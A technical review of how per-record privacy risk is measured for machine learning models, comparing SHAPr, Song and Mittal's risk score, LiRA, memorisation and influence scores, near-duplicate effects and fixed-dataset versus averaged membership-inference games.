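Suppose a target model sorts photographs into dogs and cats, and each photograph's only coordinate is the model's confidence that it shows a dog. The training set has a dog at 0.99, cats at 0.02 and 0.10, and a fourth photograph, which shows a cat but is mislabelled as a dog. The test set has a dog at 0.95 and a cat at 0.05. A target that has memorised the wrong label might put the fourth photograph at 0.90, among the dogs. With k = 1, the formula gives it an average value of +0.25, because it helps to identify the test dog. A target that has not fitted the wrong label might put it at 0.06, next to the test cat, and its value would be −0.17.

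So the sign of a SHAPr score depends partly on whether this particular target model fits the record's label. Because the score uses this information about the target, the argument that pool-only scores can predict membership only at chance does not apply to SHAPr, and any success it has can't be credited to averaging alone. Since many classifiers fit nearly all of their training labels, most training records should have scores above zero.

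### Song and Mittal's risk score

The existing measure that SHAPr had to match came from Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*. It builds on an attack that uses the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when the model is certain. Plain entropy ignores the true label, so it is 0 for a model that is certain of the right answer and also for one that is certain of a wrong answer. Song and Mittal corrected this:

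Modified entropy = −(1 − p) log p − the sum, over every wrong class i, of q(i) log(1 − q(i))

Here p is the confidence in the correct label and q(i) is the confidence in wrong class i. The modified entropy is 0 when the model is fully confident in the correct label and infinite when it is fully confident in a wrong one. The attack uses a shadow model to set a threshold for each class, and predicts that a point was in the training set if its modified entropy is below the threshold for its class.

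The privacy risk score turns the same quantity into a probability. Let f_in be how common the record's modified entropy is among the shadow model's training records of that class, and f_out how common it is among held-out records of the class. If members and non-members are equally likely beforehand, then:

Privacy risk score = f_in / (f_in + f_out)

Song and Mittal checked the score by grouping records with similar scores and counting how many were really members. On three classifiers trained on shopping records, the typical error was between 0.05 and 0.09, compared with about 0.26 for the outputs of a neural network trained as an attack, so the score is a good estimate for a group. It is less informative about one record, because two records of the same class with the same modified entropy get the same score, even if one is easy to classify and the model has memorised the other. LiRA can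 distinguish them because it computes a separate baseline for each record.

Song and Mittal also removed training records, retrained the model and measured how much each record's own modified entropy changed. The changes tended to be larger for records with higher risk scores. This result links exposure to self-attribution, whereas SHAPr uses test-attribution.

### F1 when the attack flags almost everyone

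Duddu and colleagues tested SHAPr on ten datasets. These included Song and Mittal's shopping, hospital and location records, as well as handwritten digits and census data. They took an attack's verdicts on the training records as the truth, using the modified-entropy attack and also LiRA, and asked whether SHAPr flagged the same records. Its precision, the share of flagged records that the attack caught, was 0.94 ± 0.06. Its recall, the share of caught records that SHAPr flagged, was 0.88 ± 0.06. The F1 score combines the two:

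F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.88 give a high F1 of about 0.91, but F1 depends heavily on how many records the attack catches. If the attack labels a share b of the training records as members, a score that flags every record has a precision of b, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2b / (1 + b). Flagging 88 per cent of the records at random gives a precision of b and a recall of 0.88.

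| Share of training records the attack catches | F1 if the score flags every record | F1 if it flags 88% at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 94% | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The last row exactly matches SHAPr's average precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.88. The published figures would therefore be impressive if the attacks caught half of the training records, but would be no evidence for the score if they caught 94 per cent.

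Song and Mittal's results suggest that the high rates are realistic. When they guessed "member" for every risk score above 0.5, they correctly identified 94.3 per cent of the training records for an undefended hospital classifier and 90.9 per cent for an undefended shopping one. The rates may be lower for other models and datasets, but a high F1 means little unless we know them.

The same figures show that the label "susceptible" only weakly separates members from non-members. On the shopping classifier, the guesses had a precision of 61.6 per cent on an even mix of the two. Together with the recall, this implies that about 57 per cent of non-members, shoppers whose records were not in the training data, also got the label.

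The comparison between SHAPr and Song and Mittal's score has another problem when the modified-entropy attack is used as the ground truth. Song and Mittal's score is above 0.5 when the record's modified entropy is more common among members than among non-members of its class, which is nearly the rule the attack applies. The score should therefore agree with the attack almost by construction. LiRA is a fairer ground truth for comparing the two scores, provided that it uses a strict threshold.

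Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, used a test that avoids the base-rate problem. They called a training picture vulnerable only if LiRA identified it as a training picture at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, 2,435 of the 25,000 training pictures were vulnerable. They then counted how many of the pictures ranked highest by a risk score were vulnerable. A random ranking would get about 10 per cent right, which leaves plenty of room for a useful score to do better. The set of vulnerable pictures is somewhat unstable, since Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's rankings are more consistent across runs than the sets it picks out at such strict thresholds.

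### Records with negative values

Duddu and colleagues also claimed that records with negative values are less exposed. Such records tend to have a high loss, and many attacks treat a high loss as a sign that a record was not in the training data. Mesana and colleagues later found the opposite on nearest-neighbour models, where the records most harmful to accuracy were often highly exposed. The two studies used different coordinates for the records. Mesana and colleagues took theirs from a network that was not trained for the task, so a mislabelled record stays near similar records and gets a negative value. SHAPr takes them from the target model, which may have moved the record to the class of its wrong label.

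SHAPr assumes that training points with high loss are less vulnerable to attack, but the results of Pollock and colleagues contradict this. Of the 1,250 training pictures with the highest final loss, 20 per cent were vulnerable to LiRA, whereas only 5 per cent of the 1,250 with the lowest loss were vulnerable to LiRA or either of two other strong attacks. Final loss is still a poor guide to vulnerability, since four out of five high-loss pictures were not vulnerable to LiRA.

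An attacker can identify a record as a training member despite its high loss if the loss would have been much higher without training on it. Suppose that models trained with a record have average log-odds of −1 on it and models trained without it have −6, each with a standard deviation of 1. A target model with log-odds of −1 gives the correct label a confidence of only 27 per cent, so a loss-threshold attack would probably guess "non-member". But the log likelihood ratio is 5 × (−1 + 3.5) = 12.5, which is very strong evidence of membership.

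Pollock and colleagues also compared two groups of 100 pictures that the model was slow to learn. In the group that it eventually fitted well, 29 per cent were vulnerable, and in the group whose loss stayed high, 12 per cent were. They set these figures against an average of 5 per cent, but 2,435 out of 25,000 is nearly 10 per cent. With only 100 pictures, 12 per cent is not clearly above that. The comparison does show that the most exposed pictures need not have a high final loss, and that those with a high loss are no safer than average. (Pollock and colleagues tested "SHAP values" too, with poor results, but these divide a prediction among the features of the input and not among training records, so they have no bearing on SHAPr.)

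*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) suggests an explanation for this. It traces a record's exposure to the combination of its geometric influence on the model's parameters and how badly the model fits it, and finds the highest risk where both are large. A record can have both properties without improving test accuracy.

### Why valuable records can look more exposed

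A later study seems to support SHAPr. In *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024) calculated nearest-neighbour Shapley values and attacked the 10,000 most and 10,000 least valuable training pictures. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the attack identified 10.2 times as many of the most valuable pictures as of the least valuable on CIFAR-10, and 27.9 times as many on TinyImageNet. Three other attacks also did steadily better as value increased.

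The main attack measures how far a picture is from the model's decision boundary, and the other three use the model's confidence or entropy. None of the four is LiRA. Wen and colleagues found that valuable pictures tend to have a lower loss and to lie farther from the boundary, and they attribute this to valuable pictures being easier to learn. An easy picture would pass a fixed threshold more often even if the model had never trained on it. Separating exposure from easiness would require comparing valuable members with equally valuable non-members, but the study compares each group with the whole test set.

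Wen and colleagues partly recognise this and suggest comparing each record with others of similar difficulty. They added a multiple of the Shapley value to the attack's score, choosing the multiple by trial and error, and got better attacks. This use of the value is easier to defend, because the attacker can estimate from it what to expect of a record, then measure from the target's output how far this model departs from that. The attacker doesn't need the real training set. Shapley values for 1,000 images, calculated from a sample of 10,000, had a correlation of 0.957 with those from the full dataset.

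### Acting on the scores

Duddu and colleagues deleted the records with the highest SHAPr scores from all ten datasets, removing up to half of the data, and found that this did not necessarily reduce the risk to the records that remained. When Wen and colleagues removed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the highest Shapley values, the values of 99 per cent of the next 10,000 rose. They link this to an earlier finding that removing the most exposed records exposes others. Part of the rise is arithmetic, though. If accuracy barely falls, fewer records share almost the same total, so their average value goes up whether or not their privacy changes.

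Publishing the scores is itself a privacy risk, because one record's value depends on which others are present. An identical copy can halve a record's value, so a contributor who sees the lower value may be able to infer that someone else supplied the same record. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) demonstrated a membership attack that detects whether a particular record is present from changes in the nearest-neighbour Shapley values of other records. Differential privacy, the usual protection, adds enough random noise to hide any one record's contribution. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) explains why this is difficult for Data Shapley. Each record appears in many of the subsets used to compute every score, and for deep learning there is no tight bound on how much a single record can change a model's performance, so it is hard to know how much noise is enough.

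## Memorisation scores and near-duplicate training examples

SHAPr uses a record's effect on test accuracy as a stand-in for memorisation. Feldman and Zhang had already measured memorisation directly, by training thousands of models, and later researchers adapted their method to language models. The resulting scores average over models, so one score can describe very different effects on individual models. They also measure the effect of removing a single example, so a record can get a low score because its near-duplicates remain in the data, even when a model can reproduce much of its text. Examining one model would remove the averaging but not the problem with near-duplicates.

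### Estimating the score from random subsets

Computing memorisation scores directly from their definition requires a separate set of training runs without each example. Feldman and Zhang estimated that this would take millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples, even if a standard deviation of 0.1 in the estimated scores were acceptable. They avoided this by using every model to score all the examples.

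1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each with 70 per cent of the examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each example, separate the models trained with it from the models trained without it.
4. Compare how often the two groups predict the example's label:

Estimated memorisation score = share of models trained with the example that predict its label − share of models trained without it that do

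Larger subsets would bring the estimate closer to the original definition, but would leave fewer models trained without a given example. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. About 2,800 models trained on any given CIFAR-100 picture and about 1,200 did not, which keeps the standard error of the picture's score below 0.02.

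About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training pictures had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of randomly chosen pictures. The pictures with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Feldman and Zhang also used the same models to measure how much each training picture affects the prediction for each test picture. They looked for memorised pictures that raised the chance of a correct prediction on a test picture of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, and most of the test pictures in them depended on just one training picture. On CIFAR-100, removing the training pictures in these pairs cut accuracy on the paired test pictures from 72 to 45 per cent and made little difference to the rest of the test set. This is good evidence for Feldman's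 theory about the value of memorising rare examples. But the largest effects, above 0.4, were nearly always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it gave only 38 pictures scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full training. The shared layers had already trained on every picture, so each model was still influenced by the pictures left out of its subset.

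### Two ways to get a score of 0.5

Suppose a researcher trains models with four seeds, with and without a photograph, and records each model's confidence in the photograph's correct label. The table shows the results for two photographs, P and Q.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, models trained without it | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P, models trained with it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
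| Q, models trained without it | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Q, models trained with it | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Both photographs have a score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Training on P has a moderate effect on every model. Training on Q completely changes the prediction for two seeds and has no effect for the other two. An attacker who knew these numbers could always tell whether a target model had trained on P. For Q, the attacker would be certain about half of the models and would have to guess about the other half, which have a confidence of 0.8.

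Feldman and Zhang count right and wrong predictions instead of confidences, so the effect of an example between two runs with the same seed, one trained with it and one without, can only be −1, 0 or 1. A score of 0.5 then means that training on the example corrected the prediction for at least half of the seeds, but the exact share remains unknown. If 75 per cent of models trained with an example get it right, and 25 per cent of those trained without it do, training on it may have corrected the prediction for half of the seeds and changed nothing for the rest, or corrected it for three-quarters of the seeds and spoiled it for the others. Only pairs of runs that share a seed can distinguish these cases, and training on random subsets doesn't provide such pairs.

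### Five versions of one answer

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) adapted Feldman and Zhang's score to language models. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues used this approach to test how near-duplicates in the training data affect the score.

They worked with GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, and with questions and answers from a dataset called Natural Questions. They chose 1,000 records to appear only once. They chose another 100 and made five versions of each, consisting of the original and four copies in which a random token (a word or part of a word) replaced one token of the answer. They then fine-tuned 1,000 models, giving each of the 1,500 records an even chance of being in each model's data, and calculated the influence of every record on every record:

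Influence of record i on record t = mean loss on t in models trained without i − mean loss on t in models trained with i

Self-influence is a record's influence on itself (i = t). To measure the practical risk, Meeus and colleagues also gave a fine-tuned model each question and scored the overlap between its answer and the original using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Mean ± standard deviation | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
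|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 ± 0.286 | 0.495 ± 0.133 |
| BLEU | 0.070 ± 0.114 | 0.363 ± 0.313 |
| Top-1 Influence Margin | 9.1 ± 1.1 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records but were about five times as extractable. Someone who used self-influence to find the records most at risk of extraction would have focused on the unique records instead.

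The factor of five can mislead, because the unique records were hardly extractable at all. Their average BLEU of 0.070 is close to the 0.062 for a published example that the model had never trained on. The average of 0.363 for records with near-duplicates doesn't mean that the model copied them word for word. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model reproduced most of the original answer, with a BLEU of 0.50, but named the wrong man and the wrong decade. The large standard deviation shows that some records with near-duplicates were much more extractable than others.

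Self-influence falls because most models trained without a record have still trained on another version of it. Each of the other four versions is left out with probability one half, so only one in 16 of these models lacks all four. The other 15 in 16 have learned most of the answer from at least one other version.

Some invented numbers show that this can account for the whole drop. Suppose that the versions are interchangeable, and that the first one a model trains on lowers the loss on the answer by 1.4, the second by a further 0.8, and the next three by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Among models without a given version, the chances of having 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the others are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 in 16. Then:

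Self-influence = (1 × 1.4 + 4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1) / 16 = 0.49

This is almost exactly the measured value, although the five versions together lower the loss by 2.9, twice as much as a unique record does. The score also depends on the subset size. With Feldman and Zhang's 70 per cent subsets, all four other versions would be missing less than 1 per cent of the time. With the full dataset, as in a leave-one-out score, they would never be missing, and removing one version would raise the loss by only 0.1.

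### The Top-1 Influence Margin

A low self-influence can mean that near-duplicates share the effect, or simply that the record is easy to predict. Meeus and colleagues therefore looked at the influence of all the training records on a given record. For a typical unique record, its own influence stood far above the rest. For one with near-duplicates, the five largest influences came from its five versions and were of similar size. They summarised the difference in one number:

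Top-1 Influence Margin = largest influence on the record / second-largest influence on it

If the versions were perfectly interchangeable, as in the invented example, the margin would be 1. The measured average was 1.3 for records with near-duplicates and 9.1 for unique ones. The gap between these averages is more than five times the sum of the two standard deviations, while the corresponding gap for self-influence is about twice the sum. The margin therefore separates the groups much better, but it does not measure how much a model has memorised, because a ratio can be the same whether the influences are large or small.

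Meeus and colleagues then tried the margin on real data. They trained 1,000 image classifiers using 20,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, and considered only pictures with above-median self-influence. The picture with the smallest margin had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another picture's influence on it was 0.6681. The two were visibly near-duplicates, as were the pairs with the next five smallest margins. The margin can therefore find near-duplicates that nobody planted, but six pairs are too few to estimate how many it misses, and finding them required training 1,000 models.

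### Whether the record or its near-duplicates were in the data

Near-duplicates seem to make membership attacks easier. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial passages of 100 tokens into books and fine-tuned a language model on those books. An attack on the passages had an AUC of 0.59 when each appeared once and 0.90 when each appeared ten times. When nine of the ten copies had four tokens replaced, the AUC was still 0.87. Such variants are common in The Pile, a widely used training dataset, where almost 30 per cent of the repeated sequences that Shilov and colleagues examined also had a version with at most four tokens changed.

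However, the non-members in this experiment had no near-duplicates in the training data, so the attack could succeed by detecting any version of a passage, without establishing that the exact passage was there. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the exact record and its near-duplicates by independently varying whether a model trained on each.

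For image classifiers, near-duplicates almost completely hid whether a picture itself was in the training data. Liu and colleagues tested membership inference attacks, which try to detect this, and measured an attack's advantage as twice the distance of its AUC from 0.5, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On vulnerable CIFAR-10 pictures, the advantage was 0.55 without near-duplicates but 0.11 when the training data included eight altered copies, with or without the original. The attacks stayed near chance even when the attacker's shadow models had trained on the altered copies.

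The exact training example was easier to detect in language models. With near-duplicates always present, the AUC for detecting the exact news article was 0.75. To test whether the task explains the difference, Liu and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same news texts in two ways. The AUC was 0.53 when the network learned to classify the texts and 1.00 when it learned to predict their words. They argue that a classifier gains nothing from an example that near-duplicates already cover, whereas further training on an exact sequence keeps lowering a language model's loss on it. This is consistent with Meeus and colleagues' finding that self-influence in their language models was reduced but not zero.

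Despite the trace, LiRA, a standard audit, was unreliable. Liu and colleagues set its thresholds to allow 1 per cent false positives, using models trained on neither the article nor its near-duplicates. When a model had trained on the near-duplicates but not the article, LiRA wrongly classified the article as training data 99.7 per cent of the time.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) shows that, for a loss between 0 and 1 and with all other records fixed, a record's self-influence matches the definition of a membership attack's advantage on that record. When a record has near-duplicates, a low score can correctly indicate that an attacker would struggle to detect that exact copy, but it is a poor measure of whether the content is exposed. If a hospital copies a patient's notes from one visit to the next with small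 changes, each note may have a low score while a model trained on all of them reveals most of their content.

### Memorisation by one trained model

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, object to the averaging over models. They call the quantity that Feldman and Zhang estimate "architectural" memorisation, because it describes a kind of model rather than one particular trained model. For a single model, memorisation of a sequence is the difference between how well the model predicts the sequence and how well it would have predicted the sequence without training on it. Observing the second quantity requires another training run.

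Lesci and colleagues estimate it with a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences. It needs only checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Let g be the step at which the model trains on a batch of sequences:

Memorisation of the batch at a later checkpoint = change in the batch's mean log-likelihood since just before step g − change in the mean log-likelihood of held-out sequences over the same period

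Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a sequence. If it rises by 30 on average for the batch and by 20 for the held-out sequences, the memorisation estimate is 10. The other 20 would have happened without training on that batch.

The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that if the model had not trained on the batch, the batch's log-likelihood would have changed by the same amount as that of the held-out sequences. This is weaker than requiring the batch and the held-out sequences to be random samples from the same source, because the batch can be easier or harder to begin with. The second is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

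Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints. Memorisation immediately after training on a batch was stronger when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was higher. It then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models memorised more and retained more, while the smallest retained nothing detectable. At the end of the first pass through the data, many batches no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the most recent batches had the largest effects. The pattern for the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the pattern for the 410-million-parameter model.

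The original Pythia study found that the order of the data made no difference to memorisation. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) credits Lesci and colleagues and a 2026 study with showing, through better methods, that it does. If so, a case like photograph Q could arise in practice. A sequence may come early in one run and late in another, and have a lasting effect only in the run where it comes late. A score averaged over data orders would be moderate, which wouldn't accurately describe either model.

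Because Lesci and colleagues used a single run, they had to average over examples. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they treated all the sequences between two checkpoints as one group. Each group has about a million sequences, and they sampled about 100 of them. An estimate of 10 could mean an effect of 10 on every sequence, or of 100 on a tenth of them and none on the rest. The 0.5 score is ambiguous in the same way, except that it averages over seeds instead of sequences. A later study by Lesci and other colleagues, on how a model's vocabulary affects its predictions, has the same limit. It compares word fragments that only just made it into the vocabulary with those that only just missed. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that such designs cannot give the effect for an individual case.

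Using very few models does not by itself solve the problem. *TRAP* (2026) trains one model on each half of the data and compares their predictions for an example that only one of them was trained on. This gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect, but the estimate is noisy because the two models also differ in all their other data and in the randomness of training.

To measure the effect of one example on one model, researchers have to repeat the training run with everything else unchanged. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this with small language models, using eight seeds. Models with the same seed were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one row of the batch received a different passage. Fifty steps later, for every seed, the model that had seen a passage predicted it better than the model that had seen another passage in its place. Seeing the passage lowered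 the loss on it by an average of 0.039 per token when it was about an invented person and 0.044 when it was about a real one. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could detect neither effect, but the gains may not have vanished. The smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 0.025 for the invented person and 0.079 for the real one, so more than half of the first gain and all of the second could have remained.

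### Removing near-duplicates together

Repeating a run with the same seed would distinguish photograph P from photograph Q, because it gives the effect on each model separately. It would not help with the five versions of one answer. If a model has trained on all five, an exact repeat of its run without one of them would raise the loss by only about 0.1 in the invented example. That would be the true effect of that version on that model, but it would be almost no guide to how well the model has memorised the answer.

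Lesci and colleagues' method has the same difficulty. If near-duplicates of a sequence come earlier in training, the model already predicts the sequence well before step g, and training on it improves the prediction little. If they come later, their effect can be mistaken for memorisation of the sequence itself, unless the held-out sequences have as many near-duplicates in the data. Lesci and colleagues reduced the problem by using the Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile.

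Removing all the versions together does help, and in the example it raises the loss by 2.9. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) draws the same distinction for requests to delete data from a model. It uses "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing everything the model knows about the behaviour or concept they represent. After perfect untraining, a model may still predict the deleted examples correctly because it has learned from similar ones.

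Removing a whole group of near-duplicates requires finding all of them. Liu and colleagues removed news articles that shared at least 80 per cent of their five-token sequences with another article, and retrained the model. Among articles whose remaining near-duplicates fell below that threshold, an audit set to allow 5 per cent false positives still wrongly flagged 92 to 99 per cent. Sometimes no single training document contains the text that a model reproduces. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on sequences that did not appear word for word in a language model's training data, and the model completed 74.4 per cent of them exactly.

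## One record's risk in one dataset and across many datasets

How easily an attacker can detect a record depends on which other records the model trained on, whether or not they are near-duplicates of it. Many measurements of per-record risk redraw the other records for every trial and average the results. *Lost in the Averages* (Krčo, Guépin and colleagues, 2025) compared this average with the risk in one fixed dataset and found that most of the records at high risk in a particular dataset looked safe on average. The difference is real, but the paper's way of counting exaggerates it.

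### Two games for one record

Krčo and colleagues call the usual way of measuring one record's risk the traditional game. Each round has four steps:

1. The challenger draws a fresh set of other records from the population.
2. The challenger flips a coin to decide whether to add the record under test.
3. The challenger trains a model on the resulting dataset, using a new seed.
4. The adversary examines the model and guesses whether the record was in the data.

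In their alternative, the model-seeded game, the other records stay the same in every round, and only the coin and the seed change. Ye and colleagues had already defined a game with a fixed record and dataset, which researchers use to check privacy guarantees against an attacker who knows all the other training records. Krčo and colleagues used this game with a weaker attacker, who has only separate data from the same population.

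After many rounds, each game gives a false positive rate and a false negative rate for the attack. Let N be the number of rounds in which the record was absent. For a fixed attack, each of these statements holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

Model-seeded game: |measured false positive rate − true rate for this dataset| ≤ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2N)

Traditional game: |measured false positive rate − mean of the true rates over all datasets| ≤ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2N)

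The same bounds apply to the false negative rate, where N is the number of rounds in which the record was present. For N = 500 and ρ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.06. Playing more rounds of the traditional game gives a better estimate of the record's average risk across datasets, but not of its risk in any one dataset.

The appropriate game depends on whether the dataset is already fixed. A hospital that has collected its records and is about to train a model has one dataset, so it needs the model-seeded game. A patient deciding whether to join a study, before anyone knows who else will join, faces a risk closer to the average across datasets.

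The model-seeded game also fits the definition of differential privacy. In its simplest form, a training algorithm is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record, in any dataset, changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Because this must hold for every dataset, it limits a record's risk in each of them:

AUC for any record in any dataset ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) plots the AUCs of attacks on individual clinical records next to their provable limits, because an average could hide the most vulnerable records. With ε = 1, no attack can have an AUC above 0.73 on any record.

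### Miss rates of 73 to 94 per cent

Krčo and colleagues tested two established synthetic data generators, Synthpop and Baynet. Such generators learn the statistical patterns in a table of real records and produce artificial records with similar patterns. Organisations use them to share data without releasing the originals. The researchers drew a target dataset of 1,000 records from each of two sets of census records, Adult and UK Census.

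For each record, each game used 500 generators trained with the record and 500 trained without it. In the model-seeded game, a random record replaced the missing one to keep the dataset the same size. The attack counts how many synthetic records match the target record on various subsets of its attributes. The attacker learns to turn these counts into an attack score using 1,000 shadow datasets drawn from separate data. A record's AUC is the chance that a generator trained with it gets a higher attack score than one trained without it.

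Krčo and colleagues called a record high-risk if its AUC was above a threshold t, usually 0.8, and defined:

Miss rate = records above t in the model-seeded game but not in the traditional game / all records above t in the model-seeded game

In the results table below, the typical gap is the root mean square difference between a record's two AUCs. The last column gives the correlation between the two AUCs, taken from the first version of the study, published in 2024.

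| Dataset | Generator | Miss rate at 0.8 | Typical gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Synthpop | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Adult | Baynet | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| UK Census | Synthpop | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| UK Census | Baynet | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

For Adult with Synthpop, the two AUCs differed by more than 0.1 for 15 per cent of records, and by as much as 0.26. Krčo and colleagues also put one Adult record into 15 random datasets and played the model-seeded game in each. The record's AUC ranged from about 0.5 to about 0.8. The traditional game gave 0.62, which would understate the record's risk in some of these datasets and overstate it in others.

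Measurement error can't account for gaps of this size. In the 2024 version, the researchers repeated the measurement for ten Adult records and found that an AUC based on 1,000 generators had a standard deviation of only about 0.01.

The 2024 version also covers LiRA attacks on classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images, the miss rate was 0.40 and the correlation between the two AUCs was 0.88. Each measurement used only 256 models, so noise probably caused some of the misses.

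### Averages and a fixed threshold

The traditional and model-seeded games give almost the same risk on average. For 500 Adult records with Synthpop, the 2024 version reports a mean AUC of 0.600 in the traditional game and 0.601 in the model-seeded game. But the AUCs vary less between records in the traditional game, with a standard deviation of 0.060 compared with 0.092. Averaging over datasets pulls both high and low values towards the middle, so fewer records reach a high threshold. The miss rate counts every record that drops below the threshold for this reason, even if it still ranks near the top.

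As a rough model, suppose that the records' average AUCs are normally distributed with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.06, and that the choice of dataset adds an independent shift with standard deviation 0.07. The dataset-specific AUCs then have a standard deviation of 0.092, which matches the measured value. The shift would exceed 0.1 in either direction for about 15 per cent of records, which also matches the published result.

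Under these assumptions, about 15 records in 1,000 have a dataset-specific AUC above 0.8, but fewer than one in 1,000 has an average above 0.8. The miss rate would be at least 97 per cent. With a threshold of 0.6, it would be 27 per cent. Krčo and colleagues also found that the miss rate rose with the threshold, from somewhat above 20 per cent at 0.6.

An auditor could avoid the problem by using the traditional game only to rank the records. If the auditor picked the top 15 out of 1,000, about a quarter would be among the 15 most exposed in the actual dataset. With a correlation of 0.85, as for Baynet, about half would be. A random choice of 15 would usually include none. The average therefore helps identify records that need attention, but it would still miss half to three-quarters of the most exposed ones.

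The results for UK Census with Synthpop also show why the miss rate is a poor measure of agreement. The miss rate is the same as for Adult with Synthpop, but the correlation is 0.80 instead of 0.65. Across all generators and classifiers in the 2024 version, using either the AUC or the true positive rate, the correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.88.

(Strictly speaking, a traditional AUC is not the mean of the model-seeded AUCs. It compares models trained with the record on some datasets to models trained without it on others, so differences between datasets can blur the comparison. The nearly equal means of 0.600 and 0.601 suggest that this made little difference for Adult with Synthpop.)

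The model-seeded result is specific to the training data but averages over seeds, although Krčo and colleagues describe it as specific to the released model or synthetic dataset. An AUC of 0.8 describes how well an attacker would do if the hospital trained repeatedly on the same records. The hospital releases one of those models, and a record could be much easier or much harder to detect in that model than in most of the others.

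### An attacker who knows the other records

The 2024 version also tested a better-informed attacker, again on 500 Adult records with Synthpop. In the fixed dataset, this attacker knew every training record except the one in question and could train shadow models on the same data, which raised the mean AUC from 0.601 to 0.792. When the dataset changed in every round, better information raised the mean AUC only from 0.600 to 0.636.

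The researchers take this as further evidence for fixing the dataset, but the attackers in the two games had different information. When the dataset changed in every round, the attacker could train shadow models on other datasets from the same pool but did not know which records were in the dataset under attack. If the attacker had known the other 999 records in each round, every round would have been like one with a fixed dataset. The mean AUC would then probably also have been close to 0.79, provided the fixed dataset was typical.

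The comparison is better evidence of how much an attacker gains from knowing the other records. Shadow models trained on the same records as the target differ from it only in their seeds and possibly in the one record. An attacker who doesn't know the other records must also allow for how those records could affect the output, which makes the effect of a single record harder to see. Few outsiders know 999 of the 1,000 records in a dataset, but differential privacy has to hold even against someone who does.

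### The privacy onion effect

Krčo and colleagues leave open exactly how the rest of a dataset affects a record's risk, but they suggest that a record may be an outlier in one sample and not in another. An earlier experiment on image classifiers supports this. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 classifiers on random halves of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and recorded how often LiRA was right about each picture. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures, trained new classifiers on random halves of the remaining 45,000, and ran LiRA again.

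At a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, LiRA originally caught 1.5 per cent of members. If each picture's exposure did not depend on the others, removing the 5,000 most exposed pictures from the training data would have the same result as keeping them there and leaving them out of the count. Leaving them out of the count gave 0.1 per cent. But when Carlini and colleagues removed them from the training data, LiRA caught 0.6 per cent of the remaining members, including some that had been safe before.

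Carlini and colleagues compare this to a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends only on the training examples closest to it. Those examples are the most exposed. If someone removes them and retrains the model, the next closest examples determine the boundary and become exposed in turn.

They also tested several other explanations:

- **Noise.** The scores from two separate sets of 100,000 classifiers had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed pictures were the same in both.
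- **A smaller training set.** Removing 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before.
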